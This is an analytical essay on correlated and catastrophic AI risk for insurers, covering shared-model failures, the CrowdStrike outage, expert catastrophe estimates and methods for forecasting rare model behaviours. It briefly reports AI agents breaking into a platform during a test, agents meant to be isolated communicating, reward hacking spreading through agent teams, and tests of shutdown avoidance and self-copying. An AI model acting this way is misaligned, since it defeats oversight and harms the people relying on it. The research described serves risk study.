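In Robodebt, the losses of 433,000 people had a common cause, a rule that one agency applied to all of them. Thousands of firms rent the same few AI models, so a fault in one model can cause losses at many firms that have no other connection. For an insurer, this creates accumulation risk, the risk that a common cause leads to claims on many policies at once.

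### Ten thousand firms

Suppose 10,000 firms use the same AI model, and each has a 1% chance a year of a failure that costs it $1 million. On average 100 firms have a failure, so the yearly total averages $100 million.

If the failures are independent, the number of firms affected has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so the total has a standard deviation of about $10 million. The chance of a total above $150 million is about one in a million.

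Now suppose every failure comes from a single fault in the model that affects either all the firms or none. The fault has a 1% chance of occurring each year and costs $10 billion if it does. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the standard deviation is about $1 billion, and 99 years out of 100 have no loss.

Real risks probably fall between these cases. In the middle column of the table, each firm has a 0.9% chance of a failure of its own, and there is a 0.1% chance of a shared fault that hits every firm.

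| | Independent failures | Mostly independent, with a rare shared fault | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly total | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation | $10 million | $310 million | $1 billion |
| Total in a typical year | about $100 million | about $90 million | zero |
| Chance of a total above $1 billion | practically none | 0.1% | 1% |

Each firm has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in all three columns, so no firm could tell from its own risk which column it was in. No firm can lose more than $1 million, so the individual losses have no heavy tail, and the extreme totals come entirely from the number of firms hit at once.

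In the middle column, the shared fault causes no harm in 999 years out of 1,000 and accounts for only about 10% of expected harm, but it causes nearly every extreme total.

Even weak dependence matters when there are many firms. If any two firms' failures have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

√(n · p · (1 − p) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

where n is the number of firms and p is each firm's chance of failure. A correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation in the example from $10 million to $100 million. It also takes away most of the benefit of size. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, notes that with independent users, the spread of total cost relative to its average shrinks with the square root of the number of users. Four times as many independent firms would therefore halve the relative spread, from 10% to 5%. With a correlation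 of 0.01, it stays at about 100% however many firms join.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. This is the best-known example of software failures with a common cause, though it was not an AI failure.

CrowdStrike's software runs in the core of Windows, where it can watch for attacks but an error can crash the whole machine. The update was a small file with instructions for recognising a new kind of attack. It called for 21 pieces of input, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the 21st, it read memory outside its permitted range, and Windows crashed. A bug in CrowdStrike's tool for checking such files had let this one through.

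CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then many machines were crashing every time they restarted, and technicians often had to repair them one by one. The company had sent the file to its customers all at once, and it later promised to release such updates in stages.

Microsoft estimated that the outage affected less than 1% of Windows computers, but these included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. The loss estimates differ mainly because they cover different things. Parametrix, a company that monitors and insures against outages, put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. It expected cyber insurance to pay only 10% to 20% of that, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because large companies bear much of such a loss themselves and their policies have low limits. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured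 losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its own loss at about $500 million.

The $5.4 billion figure for the Fortune 500 leaves out smaller firms, public bodies and companies outside the United States, so the worldwide loss was larger. Delta's loss was about 9% of the $5.4 billion. An analyst who counted by company would record more than a hundred losses, none of them dominant, while one who counted by underlying fault would record a single loss of more than $5 billion.

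Another outage, at a major technology provider in November 2025, cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. That estimate is very rough, but two such outages within 17 months suggest that multibillion-dollar failures at shared technology suppliers are not especially rare.

A faulty AI model could spread losses in a similar way, since its provider can change it for every customer at once. But an AI fault may be much harder to notice. CrowdStrike learned of its mistake within minutes because the machines stopped working. A model that began to misjudge loan applications would keep running, and its users might not notice for weeks.

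### Dependence on a few providers

Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of deployments of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other firms build their products. The figure is uncertain, because they take it from other sources and elsewhere describe it as a share of the market, which may be a different quantity. They also say that nobody systematically tracks the share of AI agents that depend on these three companies. But even if the companies' true share of deployments were 60%, a fault at one of them could affect many firms.

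Firms also share suppliers at other levels. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on. Some business applications have very many customers. Researchers found a flaw that affected every agent built with Agentforce, a product of the software company Salesforce, and could have exposed customer data. Trout and colleagues note that security researchers discovered most of the documented flaws and few attackers had exploited them at scale.

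A provider can change its customers' risks without making a mistake. If it retires a popular model, thousands of firms have to move to a replacement at about the same time, and safeguards they tested on the old model may work less well on the new one.

Insurance brokers have begun to warn about such failures. *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses* (Visavadia, 2026) reports Aon's warning in November 2026 that reliance on AI could create a new generation of systemic risks for insurers, from failures at major technology providers. Gallagher Re, which arranges cover for insurers themselves, expects flaws in widely used models to cause losses across many industries, which it considers hard to model with existing methods, according to *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* (Bolivar). It adds, in a passage quoted by The Royal Gazette, that such failures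 have no geographic boundaries. An insurer can limit its hurricane losses by selling policies in many regions, but this does not limit its losses from an AI failure if customers in every region use the same model.

These warnings are plausible, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Three of Trout's co-authors work for Aon, an insurance broker, and brokers earn money by arranging the kind of cover that such warnings encourage companies to buy. The warnings also describe only a possible mechanism, without establishing how often it will operate.

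### Why a second provider may not help

Using more than one provider would make the yearly total less volatile. If the 10,000 firms were split equally among three providers whose faults were independent, each fault would cost about $3.3 billion instead of $10 billion. The standard deviation of the yearly total would fall from $1 billion to about $570 million. The total would still be far more volatile than if each firm's faults were independent, and years with a loss would be about three times as common as with one provider.

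A joint study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen questions whether providers' faults are independent. The study distinguishes two ways for losses to spread (Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*). Under "concentration", firms depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. Under "correlation", separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, design or decision logic, even if they have no supplier in common.

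A firm that switches AI providers may still depend on the same supplier, because two AI products may run on the same underlying model or in the same cloud. Suppose a firm keeps a second provider as a backup, and each provider has a 1% chance of being down on a given day. If outages are independent, both are down on one day in 10,000. If a tenth of each provider's outages have a cause that also takes down the other, both are down on about one day in 925. The backup still helps a lot, but the firm loses all service almost eleven times as often as it would if outages were independent.

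AI failures can be correlated across organisations without any system going offline. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) describes how two organisations with different AI products could make similar mistakes because both systems learned from similar information or rely on similar assumptions. For example, two lenders could both underestimate the risk of the same kind of borrower. Each would see its losses as ordinary bad judgement, and no one would see the pattern until someone compared claims or complaints across firms.

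Competition between AI developers may make this worse. Insurance Business reports a concern that developers who tune their models to score well on narrow benchmarks will make them more alike. Its article *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* also reports that the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, has warned that widespread use of similar models can lead to correlated exposures.

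The Zurich study is based on 50 interviews between July and September 2026, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. It does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost, so it gives good reasons not to treat two providers as independent but does not estimate how dependent they are.

Backups can also make providers depend on one another. If three providers of equal size shared the market and one failed, the other two would each suddenly face up to 50% more demand, which might overload them. Trout and colleagues suggest standard rules for spreading demand across providers in an emergency. At present each developer decides how to handle this, usually with its own service in mind.

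### Links between AI agents

The failures above have a common source, but agents that interact can also pass failures to each other. In one early case, users got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to play an "evil" character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found these posts when it searched the web, and the character apparently became easier to bring out. Trout and colleagues call this a feedback loop that nobody designed. They also report that researchers have demonstrated malicious instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent, although no such attack has caused a major loss.

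More recent evidence concerns agents that work near each other. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents meant to be isolated had communicated, and that many of them joined the attack. In experiments that Sumer Vaid published in November, agents that seldom cheated alone often cheated after a teammate had got away with it (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, 2026).

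A simple epidemic model shows why such links matter. Suppose each misbehaving agent leads an average of R others to misbehave. If R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches 1/(1 − R) agents on average, which is 2 agents when R is 0.5 and 100 when R is 0.99. At R = 1, the size of an outbreak has a heavy tail with α = 0.5, so only the number of agents limits the average size. If R is above 1, a single case may spread through much of the population.

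So a small rise in how easily agents influence each other could turn many small incidents into an occasional huge one. Nobody knows the value of R for agents in ordinary use. METR and Vaid studied agents in tests and experiments, and agents that work for different companies usually have less contact than teammates. In the METR case, it is also hard to tell whether the agents influenced each other, since agents built on similar models might have made the same choice without communicating.

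### How far one fault can travel

A good reply to all this is that users of the same model run different versions of it, give it different tasks and surround it with different safeguards.

Suppose a fault appears in a version that half of the 10,000 firms use. The fault affects only one task, which 40% of firms give the model, and a quarter of firms lack the safeguard that would catch it. If these three characteristics are unrelated, the fault harms 5% of the firms, or 500, and costs $500 million instead of $10 billion.

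That is a large reduction, but $500 million is still five times the average yearly total. The characteristics may also be correlated, since firms that adopt each new version early might be the same ones that give agents risky tasks and neglect safeguards. In the worst case, every firm without the safeguard would also use the faulty version for the risky task, and the fault would harm 2,500 firms at a cost of $2.5 billion.

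These differences should help most against bad outputs that matter only in particular settings. They help least against an outage, since a firm whose model is offline loses service whatever its safeguards, unless it has a working backup. Trout and colleagues say that most application developers keep backups with other providers ready to take over, and that each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways.

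They also think it helps that AI companies replace their technology quickly, because hidden flaws have less time to build up. But frequent updates also create more chances for a new fault to reach everyone, as when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed its customers' computers.

Losses are also limited because people can often undo the damage. The Actuarial Review reports researcher Tom Johansmeyer's argument that cyber events are reversible, which puts a lower ceiling on their losses than on those of other systemic risks. The CrowdStrike outage supports his argument, since the companies got their machines back, though Delta could not recover the revenue from its cancelled flights. AI failures may be less reversible. In the same article, Jess Fung, head of cyber analytics at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, says that the irreparable harm from some AI mishaps is new. For example, no one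 can reverse a death or recover a payment that an agent has sent to a criminal who has already spent it.

### No history of shared AI failures

An insurer would normally settle these questions with loss data, but the few years since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are far too short a record for estimating how strongly AI failures depend on each other. Even if the chance of a major loss from a shared AI fault were 53% a year, there would still be a 5% probability of four years in a row without one. Ruling out a chance of 1% a year with the same confidence would take about 300 years without such a loss, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout.

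Data from more firms would not make up for the missing years. If 10,000 firms go a year without a shared fault, that is one observation of whether such a fault occurs, just as the 433,000 Robodebt debts were one observation of a faulty rule.

Providers' outage records can show how often many users lose service at the same time, but not how often those users receive the same wrong answer. Trout and colleagues want insurers to record which providers, clouds and tools their customers depend on. Insurers could then work out the maximum number of customers one fault could affect, but not how likely that fault is. They currently contain the risk mostly through exclusions and low policy limits.

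Without this kind of information, an ordinary loss record can be very misleading. An analyst with 20 years of data from the table's middle column would have a 98% chance of seeing only ordinary years, with totals near $90 million and a standard deviation below $10 million. The analyst could not tell from those figures that a $10 billion year was possible.

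## Models of AI catastrophe

In the example of the 10,000 firms, a shared fault that nobody had yet seen accounted for a tenth of the expected harm. A larger unseen event could account for nearly all of it. Loss records cannot show how much of the expected harm from AI comes from such events, because the worst ones people worry about have never happened. The alternatives are formal models and expert opinion.

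### The break-even probability

Suppose, using invented dollar figures, that ordinary AI failures cost $10 billion a year and that the only other possible harm is a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. A 1% chance of the catastrophe each year would add $10 billion a year to expected harm, as much as all the ordinary failures together. This break-even probability is the yearly cost of ordinary failures divided by the cost of the catastrophe.

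| Ordinary harm per year | Break-even for a $100 billion catastrophe | For $1 trillion | For $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| $100 billion | 100% | 10% | 0.1% |

The catastrophe's share of expected harm depends just as much on its probability. With the original figures, that share is 9% if the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, and 91% if it is 10%.

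Cybercrime offers a rough check on the figure for ordinary harm. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. In a survey from May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median AI expert expected these losses to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. If the $24 billion difference were the ordinary harm from AI, the break-even probability for a $1 trillion catastrophe would be 2.4% a year. But the difference covers only one kind of harm, and it leaves out whatever AI contributes to crime in the slow case.

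Counting deaths lowers the break-even probability much further. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, would cost $4.8 quadrillion at the $6 million per death that the nuclear researchers used. At a yearly probability of 1 in 480,000, its expected cost would equal $10 billion a year of ordinary harm.

### A known distribution with a rare extreme draw

The break-even calculation allows only two sizes of loss. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, replaces them with two distributions. With probability 1 − ε, a loss comes from a distribution already known from similar systems without AI. With the small probability ε, it comes from a heavy-tailed one:

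P(loss > x) = (1 − ε) · P(ordinary loss > x) + ε · P(extreme loss > x)

Perrier applies this to an imaginary delivery business in which AI can take over demand forecasting, warehouse picking and transport. Picking an order takes 10 units of time on average without AI and 8 with it, except that in 2% of AI-assisted cases the time comes from a Pareto distribution. A simulation repeatedly draws a result for each stage, allowing for links between the stages, and adds up the results.

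Perrier chose all the inputs, including the 2% and the heavy tail, and the simulation only calculates their combined effect. In one version, using AI at every stage cuts the share of totals above 30 from 17% to 5% but raises the average of the worst 5% of totals from about 50 to 63. Counting only the totals above 30 would therefore miss that the worst ones got larger. In another version, where each stage moves between states such as "minor failure" and "major failure", AI also makes large totals more common, raising the share above 100 from 4% to 11%. One of the "extreme" distributions is not extreme, because its rare forecasting errors average 3.7, while the ordinary errors they are supposed to exceed have a standard deviation of 10.

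If a loss has probability ε of being extreme, and ordinary losses average m and extreme ones M, the expected loss is (1 − ε)m + εM. When ε is 2%, extreme losses account for more than half of the expected loss once M is over 49 times m. When ε is one in a million, M has to be about a million times m. But if extreme losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1 or less, M is infinite and extreme losses dominate for any ε above zero, so an analyst who picks such a tail has already assumed that they dominate.

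Perrier suggests borrowing the initial distributions from comparable technologies and revising ε and the tail as data on AI arrive. This could work for a warehouse. At one run a day and an ε of 2%, it would take about 1,000 days to collect 20 extreme cases, enough for a rough estimate of the tail. But if ε were one in a million, the average wait for a single extreme case would be about 2,700 years, and until then no one could estimate from the data how bad such a case would be.

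### Crossing a threshold

In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) tries to explain where extreme losses come from. The model has a quantity s that fluctuates at random. Perrier leaves open what s is, but it could be the computing power used in training, the strength of attacks on a system, or how independently the system acts. While s is below a critical value c, the system stays in a safe state and does no harm. When s rises above c, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a very different state, causing large damage.

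Perrier's theorem has two parts. The probability of a very large loss is supposed to approach the probability of crossing the threshold, and the losses are supposed to have a tail like a Pareto distribution. The proof requires the damage to be greatest just past the threshold. But in Perrier's worked example the damage grows with the distance past it:

damage = k · (s − c)^q

where k and q are positive constants. Damage just past the threshold is then close to zero, so there is no jump, and a larger loss requires a larger s. The tail of the losses comes from the tail of s. If s has a Pareto tail with exponent 1.5 and q is 2, the losses have an exponent of 0.75 and an infinite mean. If s has an exponential tail, the losses are never Pareto, and with q at 1 their tail is light. The Pareto tail is therefore an assumption here as well.

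The theorem would hold if damage equalled k/(s − c)^q, which grows without limit as s falls towards c. A loss would then exceed y only if s fell within a narrow band just above c, of width (k/y)^(1/q). The chance of that is proportional to the band's width, so ordinary fluctuations in s would produce losses with a Pareto tail with exponent 1/q. But a system barely over the threshold would also do far more damage than one well past it, which is hard to believe if s is computing power.

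If crossing the threshold causes a fixed amount of damage, the model reduces to the break-even calculation, but it still shows how much a small rise in the average can change the probability of crossing. Suppose s follows a bell curve and the threshold is three standard deviations above the average. The chance of crossing is 0.13%. If the average rises by half a standard deviation, the chance rises to 0.62%, nearly five times as high, although the system would still behave normally almost all the time.

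To use the model, an analyst would need to know what s is, how it varies and where the threshold lies. Ordinary records could show how s varies, but not where the threshold is if no system has crossed it. Near misses or deliberate stress tests might give some indication of where it lies.

### What experts and forecasters expect

Since nobody can fit these models to data, estimates of the risk of catastrophe rest mostly on judgement. In its survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. In the survey's "slow" scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

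| Median expert estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If the risk is the same every year, the estimates for 2100 imply a yearly probability of about 0.03% in the slow case and 0.14% in the rapid one. Each catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, so expected deaths average about 215,000 a year in the slow case and 1.1 million in the rapid one. To match even the lower figure, ordinary AI failures would have to kill about 600 times as many people each year as the two Boeing crashes did combined. If the estimates are right, most expected deaths from AI come from a kind of event that has never happened.

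Survey respondents also estimated the chance of a much smaller event by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert put it at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%. Each Boeing crash would qualify if the MCAS system counted as AI, so an event of this size may already have happened. An event that killed just over 50 people would add almost nothing to the expected total harm.

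Combining the slow and rapid figures requires a probability for each scenario, and usable probabilities are hard to find. An earlier survey asked the same panel what share of its members would eventually pick each scenario as the closest to reality. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* was revised after readers objected that it had presented the answers as ordinary probabilities.

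Researchers also disagree widely, which a median does not show. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) summarises a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. An analyst who trusts every respondent equally should calculate expected harm from the mean, which gives a result more than three times as high as the median does.

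A mean estimate can depend on very few people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known figures that range from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists. If 99 people say 0.01% and one says 99.9%, the mean is about 1%, and that one person accounts for about 99% of it.

Estimates differ partly because of who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60% when organisers put an adapted version of the researchers' question to the audience of a Harvard event. People who attend such events are probably more worried than most, but the changed wording and advances in AI since the researchers were surveyed may also have affected the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that selection can also bias surveys towards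 researchers who are optimistic about their field, and that different wordings produce substantially different answers.

Researchers at the leading AI companies have recently given high estimates of the risk. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That is about 1% a year, several times the panel's estimate in the rapid case, which was for a less severe outcome. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. These researchers know the technology well, but they read the same arguments and talk to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judgements would be.

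AI models are an extreme case of this. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 of them, and the median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their answers vary far less than people's do, but 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Many of the models were probably trained on the same published surveys, so their answers are closer to one opinion than to 241 independent ones.

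Forecasters' track record gives little help in choosing between estimates. In 2022 a forecasting tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all topics, and people who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than the others.

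The current panel's experts think rapid AI progress makes a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely, so if they too underestimate the speed of progress, their overall estimates of risk are too low by their own reasoning. The long-term forecasts are almost impossible to test. Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence for a forecast of 2% over one of 10%, because the first gave that outcome a 98% chance and the second gave it 90%.

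### Catastrophe by accumulation

The panel's question assumes that people could recognise a catastrophe as directly caused by AI. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that the cause might be much less clear. Her paper concerns existential catastrophes, which wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In the usual "decisive" view, an abrupt event causes the catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to pursue a badly chosen goal. The philosopher Toby Ord likewise defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". In Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" alternative, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

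Her main example is set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and mass surveillance has worn away trust in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets collapse, populations and governments are too distrustful to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

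The trigger in this story is not modest, since blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. Banking is a better example. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who builds on Kasirzadeh's distinction, describes how deregulation led banks to hold less and less cash over several decades. Because banks could still survive shocks by borrowing from each other, no failures prompted stricter rules until reserves had fallen too low. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, likewise treats gradual and sudden loss of control over AI as separate risks, and notes that minor failures in tightly connected systems can combine into a catastrophe even when each part seems to work.

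Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows how fast a disruption can spread, but most economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that such a disruption would be permanent. Connections between countries also let them help each other.

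Another objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and a reason to build better monitoring. This is a reasonable research plan, but she does not try to locate the critical thresholds, so her hypothesis does not yet give a probability that could be used in a sum of expected harm.

### The trigger or the build-up

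Suppose a society faces one shock a year. Shock sizes follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the society collapses if a shock exceeds its resilience. With a resilience of 20, the chance of collapse is about two in a billion a year. Now suppose 15 AI-related disruptions each lower resilience by 1, leaving it at 5. The chance of collapse rises to 0.7% a year. If a shock of size 6 then arrives, the society collapses, although it would have survived the same shock before the disruptions.

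Both the shock and the disruptions were necessary, but it is usually more useful to call the disruptions the cause. Without that shock, another large enough to cause a collapse would have followed after about 150 years on average, or after less than three years if resilience had fallen further to 1. When many other shocks could cause a collapse, preventing one only delays it. The trigger matters more as a cause when resilience is still high and only an exceptional shock could cause a collapse.

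Under both the decisive and accumulative views, one event at the end would account for almost all the harm, so a record of losses would look much the same. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is about what makes that event possible, and doesn't imply that total harm is spread over many small events.

This example breaks the independence assumption behind the single-big-jump principle, because each disruption makes a collapse 2.7 times as likely. If a collapse costs $100 trillion, the first disruption adds about $350,000 to the expected annual cost of collapse, and the fifteenth adds about $430 billion. An analyst who recorded 15 equal, minor losses and assumed they were independent would still estimate the yearly risk of collapse at two in a billion, when the actual risk would be over three million times higher.

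The insurer with exponentially distributed claims, whose reserve runs down over many claims, is a closer comparison than the insurer ruined by a single claim. But an insurer can check its reserve in its accounts, and no one has a comparable measure of a society's resilience.

### Guessed probabilities

*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) criticizes figures like Hubinger's for sounding scientific without having data behind them. The problem is worse when the possible loss is enormous, because an outcome with even a tiny guessed probability can then dominate the expected loss. Philosophers call an extreme form of this Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger can justify any demand by promising or threatening something large enough.

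At $6 million per death, the extinction of about 8 billion people would cost $48 quadrillion. A yearly probability of one in a million would add $48 billion to expected annual harm, which is 83% of the total if ordinary harm is $10 billion a year. At one in 100 million, extinction would make up less than 5%. Nobody can tell these probabilities apart by judgement, yet the choice between them determines whether extinction dominates expected harm. Counting the people who would have lived in later centuries would make the loss larger.

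Leaving catastrophes out of the sum is also a guess, because it treats their probability as zero. The objection is also much stronger against a probability of one in 100 million than against the probabilities experts give. The panel's 2% for the slow case would have to be about 300 times too high for the expected deaths to fall to 740 a year, the figure for a 1% change in suicides among ChatGPT users. An error that large is possible, since some researchers put the risk at or near zero, but the calculation does not depend on a tiny probability.

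Some decision-makers prefer a precautionary principle to expected values. Roughly, they reject any policy with a significant chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh points out that their decisions then depend on which choices they group together. Suppose that each of 1,000 new AI systems has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone who assesses the systems one at a time will probably approve all of them, while someone who assesses them together faces a risk of about 1% that at least one catastrophe will occur. The principle does not specify which grouping is right.

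## Monitoring for frequent and for rare failures

A company can directly measure how often its AI system's frequent failures occur by checking a random sample of conversations or tasks and dividing the number of failures by the number of checks. If 100 of 10,000 sampled answers contain a harmful error, the error rate is about 1%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. Multiplying the rate by the exposure (the total number of answers) estimates the number of harmful errors across all users.

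The standard error of a failure rate, as a fraction of the rate, is about one over the square root of the number of failures observed. Waymo's 182 injury crashes in 271 million miles therefore give its injury-crash rate a standard error of about 7%. Its rate of crashes with serious injuries has a standard error of almost 60%, because there were only three in the same miles.

### What a clean test can rule out

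If failures are even rarer, the sample will probably contain none. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) and falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n.

Three thousand clean trials therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. A service that handles a billion queries a day could still fail on up to a million of them. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent at this scale.

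The bound is even less reassuring when a single failure could be extremely expensive. An error that costs $10 and occurs in 1% of uses has an expected cost of 10 cents per use. If another failure would cost $1 billion, its expected cost could still be as high as $3,000 per use after a million clean trials. Lowering that bound to 10 cents would take 30 billion clean trials.

This assumes that the checks catch every failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/n, and if they always miss the worst kind, no number of trials can bound its rate.

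### Forecasting rare behaviours

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows a given behaviour in answering it, rather than only whether one answer was bad. A model that nearly always refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in 10,000 attempts. Testers can estimate this chance by sampling many answers to the same query. If the behaviour is giving one specific answer, they can calculate the chance from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word.

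Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p, from −2.63 for one in a million to −1.53 for 1% and 0.37 for 50%. They take the ten highest scores in a test set and compare each with the fraction of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

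ln(fraction of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. They fit a and b by least squares and extend the line to fractions too small for the test to show. The worst of n queries typically comes from the top 1/n of the distribution, so the score at that fraction is the forecast for a deployment of n queries.

For example, suppose the line from a test of 1,000 queries puts the top 1% at a score of −2.0 and the top 0.1% at −1.6. These scores correspond to elicitation probabilities of about 0.06% and 0.7%, so sampling one answer per query would almost certainly have produced no failures. Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.4 to the highest score. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore score about −0.8, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of 11%.

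Ten scores give only a rough estimate of the slope. A Hill estimate from ten values has a standard error of about 32%, and a least-squares line is unlikely to do better. In the example, a slope error of that size would change the 11% forecast to about 6% or 18%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Jones and colleagues tested several Claude models from 2024, using 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

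The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a lognormal curve to the whole test set was too low 72% of the time. This difference is useful because a forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence.

However, the misses could be very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000.

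The choice of curve mattered even more when the researchers forecast what fraction of queries would exceed a given elicitation probability. The straight-line method was off by less than one order of magnitude on average, while the lognormal method was off by three to four. As with data breaches, curves that agree over the observed range can differ greatly beyond it.

In another experiment, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own files elsewhere, using up to 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. When none of the tested instructions had made the model prefer the harmful option, the straight-line forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, only slightly better than the lognormal method's 0.18.

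Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer in a whole deployment. That chance can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them does.

The method forecasts how often a behaviour appears, not how much harm it does. Most people who obtain dangerous instructions may never use them, while one might kill thousands. Expected harm also depends on the distribution of harm per occurrence. If that distribution has a tail exponent near 1, total harm is hard to predict even from a perfect count of occurrences.

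It also works only for behaviours that testers have thought to define, and it assumes that future queries resemble the test queries. They may not, because attackers adapt and users find new applications. The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, whereas a real service can receive billions of queries a day.

Later work has tackled some of these problems. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates each query's risk with less compute than repeated sampling. It then forecasts the risk of the worst unseen query, but its deployment set is only 2.3 times as large as its test set. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probabilities of individual rare events, which could make the forecasts' inputs more precise.

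*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a method that needs no access to a model's internal workings, and also looks for the kinds of prompt that lead to severe behaviour. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains the agent itself so that a small set of tasks gives a good forecast of its worst case on a much larger set, though that worst case could still be terrible.

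### The accident triangle and Texas City

Rare disasters would be easier to monitor if small failures reliably came before them. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers drew these numbers as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce deaths in proportion.

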